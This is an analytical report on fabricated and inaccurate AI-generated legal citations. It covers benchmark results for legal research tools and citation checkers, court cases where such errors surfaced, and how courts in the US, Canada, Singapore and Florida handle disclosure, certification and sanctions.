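Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a legal research test from October 2025, put 200 questions to three smaller legal products and ChatGPT. All four were 78% to 81% accurate. Their overall scores, which also counted the quality of sources and presentation, ranged from 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. These results are good evidence that such tools can help lawyers with research. They don't show how Westlaw or Lexis would perform, because the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vals AI also lets vendors withdraw before publication, which may make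 the remaining products look better.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the market leaders on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. These scores are probably somewhat too low, because the answer key came from government lawyers who had missed some laws. The researchers corrected the key only when rescoring a system that some of them had helped build, whose score rose from 83% to 92%. The test also involved surveying fifty states' statutes, which is a different task from finding a case.

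Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that were nonexistent or had the wrong name fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, so 6.57% isn't a current error rate, but the rise is a reason not to assume that each upgrade will reduce the problem. The later models tested also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

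Demir's October 2026 test comes closest to explaining why filings cite real cases for points they don't support. Models read a passage from a judgment with the description of a cited case removed, and had to choose the right description from a list or answer "none". In 1,670 items, the right description wasn't on the list. Six generative models, mostly cheap ones running at low reasoning settings, still chose one in 38% to 86% of those items. A lawyer who asks for authority on a point that no court has accepted puts a model in roughly this position.

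None of these results shows whether the big publishers' tools have improved since 2024. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations of legal AI in general, saying they appear slowly, cover different tasks and have trouble keeping up with the products.

### A specialist tool in United States v. Farris

*United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that a lawyer who buys a specialist product still has to check its output. Steven Howe was representing a convicted drug trafficker at public expense in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky and three other states. His staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and Howe then spent six hours adding to it.

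The judges grew suspicious when they saw the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the brief, they found three quotations that didn't appear in the sources it cited. The brief also described two earlier cases incorrectly. It said the court had reversed a longer sentence in one, although the court had upheld it. It said the court had found no evidence in the other that the defendant supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded being a supervisor.

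All of these citations would have passed an existence check because the authorities were real. Searching for the quotations would have exposed the three false ones in a few minutes, and reading the two cases would have exposed the rest. Howe admitted he had not adequately verified the draft. The court cited the study by Magesh and colleagues and told lawyers they remain responsible for checking even when a tool comes from a trusted legal publisher. It also removed Howe and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's appeal.

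Howe's six hours of work on the draft did not protect him either. A lawyer can spend a day improving a brief's argument and style without opening any of the cases it cites. A few weeks earlier, the same court had sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers over briefs with more than two dozen fake citations as well as missing quotations and unsupported points, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. Checking whether the cited cases existed would have caught much of that, but nothing in Howe's brief.

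### What automated checkers can do

Software could take over some of this work. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 short legal passages, mostly from the older appeal briefs, and planted errors in many of them. They had AI agents look for the errors using legal databases and the web. The relevant measures are recall, the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

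The agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. Most agents found over 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. The GPT-5 agent also found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page references.

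Gaps in the databases caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as fabricated, while GPT-5, which confirmed many of them elsewhere, flagged 25%. Missing page numbers in free databases also help explain the poor results on page references.

Models can miss bad citations even when they have the cited text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited page or case and asked whether it supported the claim. The models caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. In passages from court opinions, they caught only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case, tending to accept a page because it was about the same subject. The most cautious model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly flagged only 4% of valid citations in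 those passages but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but wrongly flagged 35% of valid citations.

Checking one model's answer against another's may help. Demir accepted a generative model's answer only when a different kind of model, which gives probabilities instead of text, chose the same option. This halved the number of wrong citations but sent more items to a person for review. That seems sensible in a court, where a wrong citation can do more damage than an extra lookup.

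### What a flag is worth

Suppose a court receives 20,000 citations in a month, 40 of them fabricated. It buys a checker that catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of genuine citations. Those error rates would be impressive by the standards above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Genuine | 399 | 19,561 | 19,960 |
| Total | 437 | 19,563 | 20,000 |

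The checker raises about 437 flags, of which 38 correctly identify fabricated citations. The rest, more than nine in ten, point to genuine cases. Genuine citations outnumber fabricated ones by about 500 to 1, so a small error rate on genuine citations produces far more flags than a high detection rate on fabricated ones.

A vendor could honestly advertise a much better figure for a checker with the same two error rates. In the test by Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of the citations contained an error, and with that mix about 94% of the checker's flags would be correct. A court choosing a product should therefore ask how often it wrongly flags genuine citations, and try it on the court's own past filings.

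On these numbers, automatic rejection would do serious harm. If each filing has 20 citations and the false flags fall at random, about a third of honest filings would contain at least one. In practice, the false flags would probably cluster on unpublished and obscure decisions, so the same kinds of litigant would have their filings rejected repeatedly. For someone without a lawyer and close to a deadline, a wrongly rejected filing could end the case.

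The same checker looks much more useful for deciding which citations staff should check. If each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, 437 flags take about 73 hours, while checking all 20,000 citations would take more than 3,300. Staff could clear many of the false flags by trying a second database, and the opponent or the judge might still catch the two fabrications that the checker missed. But clerks who keep finding genuine cases behind the flags may stop looking carefully before they reach a fake one.

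If a citation remains in doubt, the court can order the filer to produce the judgment. This puts the work on the filer, who should already have it. Mata showed the risk of accepting whatever copy the lawyer supplies, and in Farris the Sixth Circuit specified copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis. A self-represented litigant may not have access to either service, so a link to a court's website or a free database ought to be enough.

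### Fabrications in judges' own orders

Fake citations can also end up in a court's own orders. In Shahid v. Esaam (2025), a Georgia trial judge relied on two nonexistent cases in an order refusing to reopen a divorce. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order. American trial judges often ask the winning side for a draft, which saves time, but the judge may sign an advocate's citations without checking them. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer responded with 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant, and used one of the invented cases to ask for attorney's fees. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and sent the case back.

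In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew their own rulings. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to proceed. The company's lawyers told him that the opinion contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law, and the state's lawyers asked for an explanation.

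Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research without permission. A law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each judge wrote that the draft had gone out before the office's usual review. In all three courts, the losing side found the errors. A losing party without a lawyer or a legal database would have been much less likely to find them, and might have accepted a ruling based on law that doesn't exist.

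Neals put his unwritten ban on generative AI in writing. That makes the rule clearer, but the intern had already broken it. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final version. These checks look like the stronger safeguard because they apply to errors from any source, including a lawyer's proposed order. Printing a case proves only that it exists, so the second clerk still has to read it. Interim guidance for the federal courts, also from July 2025, allows judges and their staff to use AI but advises them to verify the output.

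## Requiring disclosure of AI use or certification of accuracy

Courts can't check every citation, so many have tried to make filers do it. A court can require filers to disclose whether they used AI, or to do so only if a judge asks. It can also require them to certify that the filing is accurate, or rely on the duties they already have. The law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker tags 190 entries as requiring "disclosure and/or verification", 479 as suggesting caution and only 5 as prohibiting AI. The first tag doesn't separate disclosure from verification, which are quite different demands.

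### Judge Starr's certificate

Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, wrote his rule in 2023, within days of the news about the fake cases in Mata. eDiscovery Today's *Mandatory Certification Regarding Generative AI Required by Texas Judge* (2023) reproduces it in full. Every attorney had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted, using "print reporters or traditional legal databases". Starr would strike the filings of any attorney who didn't file the certificate. He wrote the rule because these programs make things up and because, unlike lawyers, they have sworn no oath to set aside their biases. An attorney who thought a product was reliable enough for legal briefing could ask for permission and explain why.

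The form on the court's website, the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, doesn't disclose whether an attorney used AI. The attorney signs a single sentence promising either that AI will draft no part of any filing in the case or that a human will check what it drafts. Lawyers who never use AI sign the same sentence as those who use it every day. They also sign in advance for the whole case, perhaps months before writing an important brief. The main practical effect is that lawyers who sign can't later claim they didn't know the risk. The order didn't bind self-represented litigants.

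### The Fifth Circuit's two boxes

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar rule that would add two boxes to the certificate that accompanies a brief. It would apply to both lawyers and people without lawyers. A filer would tick one box to say that no generative AI program was used in drafting, or the other to say that one was used and that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. Ticking the second box would disclose the AI use to the judges and the other side. The court could strike the document and sanction the signer for a material misrepresentation.

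In the public comments that the Fifth Circuit (2024) published, some critics found the proposal too weak and others found it unnecessary. Gary Sasso, the president of Carlton Fields, a law firm that had banned generative AI from its legal work, thought it far too weak because a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief, have a first-year associate check the citations, and truthfully tick the box without anyone looking for authorities that ChatGPT had missed. Two other lawyers wanted the rule to require review by an attorney and not just "a human". Several commenters thought the rule pointless because a lawyer's signature already gave the same assurance. One of them, Brian King, compared court rules about AI to fads such as Cabbage Patch Kids and pet rocks. Another, Joshua Cottle, attached a second version of his argument that he had written with ChatGPT.

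In 2024, the Fifth Circuit decided not to adopt its proposed rule on AI use in filings. In its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded everyone to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*.

The same court applied existing duties in February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) described a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The judges ordered the lawyer who signed it, Heather Hersh, to explain whether and how she had verified it. She blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the court asked her directly, she admitted using it, but only to organize her arguments and break up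 long paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and fined her $2,500, partly because of these answers. The case shows that a court with no disclosure rule can still compel disclosure once it has a reason to ask.

Elrod also wrote that fabricated citations had become a greater problem since the court decided that its existing rules were enough. The two boxes might not have helped, though, because a lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases may well tick a box without reading them.

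### Compulsory disclosure in Canada

The Federal Court of Canada has required disclosure of AI-generated content since December 2023. The current version of the requirement, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), applies to documents that lawyers, parties and interveners prepare for litigation, except expert reports, which fall under a separate code. If a document contains AI-generated content, its first paragraph must say so, and may limit the declaration to particular paragraphs. The one-sentence sample declaration, for example, covers paragraphs 20 to 30.

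Filers must make a declaration when content comes directly from AI or when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". They don't need one if they ask AI to criticize a draft, consider the suggestions and make the changes by hand, or if they only use spelling and grammar tools. A lawyer who inherits a case must make their best efforts to find out whether the earlier lawyer or client used AI. The notice urges filers to verify AI-generated content, but the declaration doesn't include a statement that anyone has done so.

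The court applied the requirement to everyone because it thought it would be unfair to impose it only on self-represented litigants, even though lawyers already owe the court duties that those litigants don't. It also promised not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone.

Almost nobody complied. Schmitz's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (2024) reports that by November 2024 the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French, although it expected 24,000 cases that year. The judges posted videos explaining the rule. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that Chief Justice Paul Crampton later put the total for 2024 at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings. Crampton said people might not be using AI, might not know about the notice, or might be ignoring it on purpose.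 The first explanation can't account for much of the gap, because if AI had written part of just 1% of filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

The notice sets no penalty of its own, and the court has tended to invoke it after finding other problems in a filing. Canadian Lawyer describes a case in which Associate Judge Kathleen Ring found that a Mr. Arora had misstated the law and cited cases that don't exist. She concluded that generative AI was the only logical explanation and pointed to the missing declaration. In Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi (2025), the court removed a self-represented litigant's motion papers from its file because he had not declared his AI use and had cited a nonexistent case. In both cases, the fake citations exposed the AI use, whereas a declaration is supposed to give the court a reason to look for fake citations.

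In September 2025, the Federal Court of Canada's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still referred litigants to the 2024 notice.

### Compulsory disclosure in Texas and Georgia

In June 2024 Judge Starr's district, the Northern District of Texas, adopted a rule requiring parties to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief, effective that September (*Special Order No. 2-98*, 2024). If a filer discloses AI use, the judge may ask which parts of the brief it covers. Unlike the Canadian notice, the rule also provides that a party who files a brief without the disclosure "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared using generative artificial intelligence". Someone who uses AI and does not disclose it has therefore made a false statement to the court, even if they have never heard of the rule.

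Judge Ed Kinkeade of the Northern District of Texas applied this provision in *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc.* (2025). Joy Wilson was trying to show that a new job at KIPP, her former employer, resembled her old one. Her lawyer asked ChatGPT to compare the two job descriptions and used the results in her sworn declaration. KIPP's lawyers noticed that 11 statements it quoted from her old job description weren't in that document. Kinkeade held that by leaving out the disclosure, Wilson's lawyer had falsely certified that he hadn't used AI. But the judge based the penalty on Rule 11, which already covered the conduct because the statements had no evidence behind them. The lawyer had to pay what KIPP had spent on its reply brief and take two hours of classes on AI.

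In a 2024 case, a federal judge held that a man suing a credit union without a lawyer couldn't have broken the Texas disclosure rule by using AI to write his complaint, because a complaint isn't a brief, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024).

The Northern District of Georgia's *Standing Order* (2025) is much broader. It applies to lawyers and self-represented parties who use AI "in any capacity" to prepare a document for the court. They must name the tool and certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have independently reviewed the document for accuracy and good law. Like Judge Arteaga's order in Pennsylvania, it requires both disclosure and certification.

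### Disclosure on request in Singapore

Lawyers, prosecutors and people without lawyers may use generative AI to prepare documents for Singapore's courts, under a circular that took effect on October 1, 2024. They don't have to disclose whether they used AI unless the court asks, in which case they must also explain how they checked the output. They remain fully responsible for the contents. If they breach the circular, the court can order costs or give the document less weight or none, and lawyers may face discipline.

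Under this approach, the judge asks about AI use when the answer matters and can also ask how the filer checked the work, which is more useful to know than whether a chatbot was involved. However, someone has to become suspicious first. The judges in Fletcher had found 21 problems before they asked about AI, and a single invented case in an otherwise ordinary brief might not prompt a judge to ask.

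### New York's model rule

New York considered requiring disclosure but decided against it. In January 2026 the state courts' advisory committee on AI recommended relying on a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper", as Bloomberg Law's *Pro-AI Policies Embraced by Court Advisory Panel* (2026) reports. The courts followed this advice in Part 161 of their rules, which took effect on June 1, 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out the policy that all the state's courts, in civil and criminal cases, should not prohibit the use of AI in preparing papers or require lawyers or parties to disclose it, because the same duties apply to a submission either way.

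Judges may still write their own rules, and Part 161 encourages them to adopt a model rule. Under the model rule, a lawyer or party who uses AI to prepare a paper must carefully review it and make sure that it contains "no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". By signing the paper, they certify that they have done this review and that the paper contains no such material. The court may sanction them if they don't comply.

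The model rule applies only to people who use AI, which seems odd for a policy based on treating all submissions alike. It also defines AI very broadly, as including systems that make predictions or recommendations, which arguably covers an ordinary search engine. Both problems matter less than they would under a disclosure rule, because a filer who isn't sure whether a tool counts as AI can just check the citations, which they had to do anyway.

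Part 161 leaves judges more freedom than its policy suggests. According to the New York State Bar Association's web announcement *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System Has* (2026), individual judges may write their own AI rules, adopt the model rule or add nothing. New York lawyers therefore still have to look up each judge's rules.

### Florida's statewide certification

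Several of Florida's trial court circuits had issued orders requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. To end that kind of variation, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended Rule 2.515 for the whole state on May 28, 2026, effective June 15. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The text doesn't mention AI. A court may impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond.

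In a separate order on the same day, Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz barred courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, "whether through local administrative orders, court policies, judicial practices and procedures, or other means". Courts may still educate people about AI and warn them about sanctions. Muñiz called the local rules reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of different obligations.

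The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida (2026) responded with a new order. Its earlier AI order had covered pleadings, motions and proposed orders like the one in Shahid v. Esaam. It is less clear that the new state rule covers proposed orders, because that rule binds the person who signs a filing.

The Florida court made the change without consulting the public first, and took comments until August 11, 2026. As of early December, there was no sign that it had altered the rule in response.

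Florida's new clause about authorities is stricter than Rule 11, which asks only for what the signer believes after a reasonable inquiry. The older part of Florida's rule says that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause has no such qualification. If a Florida lawyer cites a case that doesn't exist, the representation is false however careful the lawyer was. A lawyer who had relied on the copy of Varghese that briefly appeared in Westlaw would have a good defense under Rule 11, but in Florida would avoid sanctions only if the judge, who "may" impose them, chose not to.

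### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | What triggers it | What the filer states | After a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge Starr, 2023 | Attorneys | Every case | AI won't draft filings, or a human will check them | Judge strikes filings if there is no certificate |
| Fifth Circuit proposal, never adopted | Lawyers and unrepresented filers | Every certificate of compliance | Which of the two applies | Striking and sanctions for a material misrepresentation |
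| Canada's Federal Court | Lawyers, parties, interveners | AI-generated content | That AI generated content, and where | No specific penalty |
| Northern District of Texas | Anyone filing a brief | Preparing a brief with generative AI | That they used it; which parts, if asked | Silence counts as a false certification |
| Singapore | All court users | A question from the court | Whether they used AI and how they checked it | Costs, less weight, discipline |
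| New York model rule | Lawyers and parties, where a judge adopts it | Using AI to prepare a paper | By signing, that they reviewed it and nothing is fabricated | Sanctions or other remedies |
| Florida | Everyone who signs a filing | Every filing | By signing, that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reprimand, costs, striking, contempt, dismissal |
| Existing duties (Fifth Circuit) | Lawyers and parties | Every filing | Nothing about AI unless asked | Ordinary sanctions |

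England's Civil Justice Council chose to rely on existing duties for legal argument, while New South Wales requires authors who used generative AI to state in their submissions that they have verified the citations.

### Does disclosure tell the court where to look?

The best argument for disclosure is that it helps people decide what to check. Canadian judges make this argument openly. Crampton told CBA National that an opponent who sees a declaration may examine each citation more carefully, "instead of just assuming" that the case exists and that the lawyer has described it accurately. Justice Alan Diner, who explained the rule in the English-language video, expects opposing lawyers to do most of this checking.

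Disclosure helps court staff choose which briefs to check only if careless filers disclose. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs. Filers used generative AI for 400 of them, and 20 of those 400 cite a fabricated authority. If everyone discloses, staff can check only the 400 and find all 20. Now suppose that 90% of the AI users with sound citations disclose, but only 10% of those with fabricated citations do, because people who don't check their citations don't read court notices either. The declared group has 344 briefs, 2 of them with fabricated citations, and the undeclared group has 656, 18 of them with fabricated citations. An undeclared brief is then almost five times as likely as a declared one to contain a fabricated citation, and a clerk who checks only the declared briefs will miss 18 of the 20.

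These numbers are invented, and careless filers may not be so much less likely to disclose. But the Canadian figures suggest that overall compliance can be extremely low, and four declarations can draw attention to very few filings. A court could raise the number by putting a compulsory yes-or-no question in its electronic filing system. That would reach people who had never heard of the rule, but it wouldn't do much about those who are willing to answer falsely or who don't realize that the tool they used was AI.

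As more people use AI, disclosure also becomes less useful for deciding which briefs to check. If nearly every brief carries a declaration, clerks must again check nearly all of them.

Another argument for disclosure is that having to write "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence" at the top of a brief may prompt the writer to check it. This seems most plausible for self-represented litigants, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. One reply is that a warning could prompt them just as well without asking them to reveal anything, and Florida's order specifically preserves the power to give warnings. A warning on a filing form would also reach people who don't think of themselves as AI users. It is unclear how much either reminder would help, because the people who most need it are the least likely to read it.

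### What counts as using AI?

A disclosure rule has to distinguish AI that filers must declare from software they needn't, and that distinction keeps changing. Andrew Gould, an appellate lawyer who commented on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, had never used generative AI in a brief but had begun to experiment with a new AI search function in Westlaw. He couldn't tell whether he would be using AI in "drafting" a brief if the tool found him a case that he then read and wrote about himself. Carolyn Elefant, another commenter, had used the search feature in the legal research product Casetext and couldn't find out whether it used AI.

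The Canadian court has tried harder than most to define which uses of AI filers must declare. Diner tells filers to ask whether AI did something that they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Schmitz reports that, under this test, a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after verifying every case. Filers must also declare pasting in part of an AI tool's assessment of the other side's argument or using AI to translate a decision, but they need not declare using a grammar checker.

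Someone who has watched a 14-minute video can apply that test, but it still gives some strange results. Diner said the rule doesn't apply to legal research software, but Westlaw and Lexis now build generative AI into theirs. And a filer who pastes in a chatbot's rewording of a paragraph has a co-author to declare, while one who considers the same suggestion and types it in may have nothing to declare.

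Other courts name specific products. In Texas, the Denton County District Courts' *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Lexis+ AI, ChatGPT and Claude, "and others". Lawyers can tell from the list that the big research services count, but such a list needs constant updating. The Georgia order instead covers AI in any capacity. Read literally, that could include a spellchecker, so a lawyer who followed it strictly would disclose almost everything.

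The person who signs may also not know what AI tools their colleagues used. In Mata, Peter LoDuca signed a brief that Steven Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT. The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, complained that the Fifth Circuit's proposal didn't reflect how teams of lawyers would use AI. A firm can solve this by asking everyone who worked on a brief whether they used AI, which is reasonable to expect, but it would be more useful to ask whether they read the cases.

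Unclear definitions also give the parties more to dispute. The Texas Lawbook published a warning that the Fifth Circuit's certificate could lead to "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about the certificate instead of the case. There are small signs of this in the Northern District of Texas. The credit union case led to a ruling on whether a complaint is a brief. In Wilson, the lawyer filed a notice admitting his AI use and listing the errors. KIPP moved to strike part of the notice, Wilson responded, and the judge denied the motion.

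### What honest filers give up

Gould also worried that judges would read his brief more skeptically if he ticked the second box, even if he had used AI responsibly. The Institute for Justice made a similar point, and wanted a certificate that addressed accuracy "without outing the filer" as an AI user. Both suggested almost the same fix, which was to have the filer certify that a human had reviewed any AI-generated text, without saying whether the filing contained any.

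Canada's Federal Court promises not to draw an adverse inference from a declaration of AI use. This gives filers some protection, but it doesn't bind opponents or stop clients from questioning why they are paying for AI-generated work. The promise is also in tension with the rule's purpose, which is to make people look harder at documents that carry a declaration. The two can be reconciled, since a careful lawyer has little to fear from a citation check. But filers who disclose AI use still get more scrutiny than those who hide it, which discourages disclosure. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI in court documents*, Barry Sookman saw no convincing reason to require a declaration when a human had properly verified the content.

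The objection about confidentiality is weaker. American law lets lawyers keep their work product, meaning the notes, drafts and strategy they prepare for a case, from the other side. Elefant argued that disclosure threatened this protection. She conceded that the choice of research tool probably isn't covered, but she feared that courts would go on to demand prompts. These can reveal a good deal, for example if a lawyer asks a chatbot to find the weakest point in the client's story. None of the disclosure rules described here explicitly requires prompts. A one-line declaration reveals very little, and naming the tool reveals only slightly more. The concern is more serious when a judge investigating a fabricated citation wants to know exactly what the lawyer typed, but that can happen whether or not the court has a rule on AI.

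### Does certification add anything?

The usual objection to certification is that lawyers already certify their filings. Cottle told the Fifth Circuit that Rule 11 "does the heavy lifting". The objection is right about the Fifth Circuit's proposal, at least for lawyers, because a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case is in breach whether they signed one promise or two. It applies less to Florida's rule, which removes the defense of an honest belief and states the sanctions in the same paragraph. A litigant without legal training can also understand "the legal authorities exist" more easily than a promise about good grounds.

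A certification that covers everyone also answers the Canadian court's fairness argument. That court chose disclosure partly because lawyers' professional duties don't apply to people who represent themselves. Florida put the same duty directly on both groups, but they can't fulfill it equally well. A self-represented litigant can usually find out whether a case exists. Checking that they have cited it accurately may require reading and understanding a long judgment, and the certification makes no allowance for best efforts. Judges will need to use their discretion over sanctions generously with these litigants.

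A great advantage of certification is that it can cover false citations whether or not AI produced them. Elefant pointed out that false citations are much older than ChatGPT. She quoted an old Supreme Court footnote about a prisoner who wrote legal papers for other inmates and, when he ran out of real cases, invented some, including "Aesop v. Fables". Other prisoners then copied them. A rule requiring disclosure of AI use would miss these citations. So would the Fifth Circuit's certificate, which covered only AI-generated text. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simpler version that didn't mention AI and had filers certify that all citations and legal analysis had been reviewed for accuracy.

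The wording matters because language models now make different mistakes from those in Mata. New York's model rule covers fabricated "cases, statutes, or other material". That would include the invented job description in Wilson, which Florida's clause about legal authorities would not cover. But a brief that describes a real case as holding the opposite of what it held, as in Farris, contains no fabricated case. Florida's "accurately cited" may cover this, or it may mean only that the name, volume and page are right. Existing duties still apply in both states, so a lawyer would still be responsible for the error. But a self-represented litigant who read only the new wording could reasonably think that citing a real case with the correct page number was enough. Rodriguez and Grossman's version avoids this problem because it mentions legal analysis.

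Sasso's objection applies to all of these certificates, because a brief can be accurate and still miss the most important case. Courts rely on the opponent to find what a brief leaves out. They have never tried to make lawyers certify that their research was good, and it's hard to see how they could.

A certificate also gives the judge nothing to check. Courts could add a requirement that filers link to each authority, or attach a copy if no free version is online. A clerk could then start by checking citations with missing links, and the rule would not need to define AI.

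## Choosing a sanction for fabricated authorities

Deciding what to do about a person who filed a fake citation is harder for a judge than deciding whether the citation is fake. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that in November 2025, Oregon's federal trial court took no action against a law firm that had cited two invented cases, because the firm promptly admitted the problem and took steps to fix it. A month later, the same court fined another lawyer $15,500 and threw out his clients' claims.

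Before setting a penalty, a judge has to give notice, choose which legal power to use, decide whether the lawyer had the state of mind that power requires, and work out who was responsible. These choices explain some penalties that otherwise look arbitrary.

### Notice and a chance to explain

American judges usually start with an order to show cause, in which they tell a lawyer what they suspect and ask why they shouldn't impose a sanction. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the invented airline decisions in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Judge Castel gave Peter LoDuca five weeks' notice of a hearing and listed three legal powers he might use. After learning that Steven Schwartz had done the research, Castel issued a second order so that Schwartz and the firm could respond too.

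The process can move much faster. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a prisoner sued the former head of Alabama's prisons in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. On a Thursday in May 2025, the prisoner's lawyers pointed out citations that the defense lawyers seemed to have invented. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the cases herself, and on Friday she ordered the defense lawyers to respond by Monday afternoon and appear on Wednesday. They admitted everything on Monday, and she later gave them time to add to their answers.

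A sanction imposed without advance notice can be set aside on appeal. In Fletcher v. Experian, the trial judge ordered Fletcher's side to pay attorney's fees over a poorly researched complaint, and the false quotations appeared in the appeal of that order, Legal Newsline reports. The Fifth Circuit set the fee awards aside in January 2026, and Casemine's *Pre-Deprivation Notice Required for Rule 11 Sanctions* gives lack of advance notice as a reason. The following month, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined Heather Hersh over her brief, after ordering her to explain it.

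The answers also supply much of the evidence. A useful order requires the lawyers to say who found each citation, who opened the cited case, when each lawyer learned of the problem and whether other filings contain the same mistake. In Johnson, the defense firm, Butler Snow, paid outside lawyers to check its lawyers' filings in Alabama's federal courts and the regional appeals court. The review covered every filing since April 2023 that contained citations and carried the name of any of the five lawyers. The results helped persuade Manasco not to suspend anyone.

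### The legal power and the state of mind it requires

Rule 11 works differently depending on who invokes it. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. After that, the judge only has to find that the lawyer acted unreasonably, and can make the lawyer pay the opponent's fees. If the judge acts on their own initiative, the lawyer gets no 21-day grace period, but the judge can't award fees under the rule and must find something "akin to contempt".

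Federal courts in New York take that phrase to require subjective bad faith, so carelessness isn't enough. Castel found bad faith partly on the basis of conscious avoidance, which means suspecting the truth and deliberately not confirming it. He also reasoned that a poor inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that signing a document after making no inquiry was bad faith. LoDuca had read none of the cases he cited. On this reasoning, a lawyer who checked a few citations and then gave up might avoid a finding of bad faith.

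Manasco doesn't think Rule 11 requires subjective bad faith, even when the judge acts without a request from a party. But she couldn't use the rule because the false citations were in two discovery motions, which concern the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 excludes those. The discovery rules gave her no power to sanction false statements of law, and she wasn't convinced that Alabama's ethics rule against knowing falsehoods covered lawyers who hadn't bothered to check. That left the court's inherent power, which is judges' authority to control their own proceedings without a specific rule.

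A court can impose sanctions under its inherent power only if it finds bad faith or something equivalent. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had put citations from ChatGPT into both motions without checking any of them. Manasco found this reckless enough to meet that standard, largely because courts and his own firm had warned him so often. The warnings also helped the firm.

A lawyer can cite a nonexistent case without much fault. According to a database kept by researcher Damien Charlotin, a California federal judge in Gharavi v. Google refused to impose sanctions over a fake citation because the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service.

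English judges can act on a lower degree of fault, at least when only money is at stake. A wasted costs order makes a lawyer pay costs caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. In the housing case described in ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025), the first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

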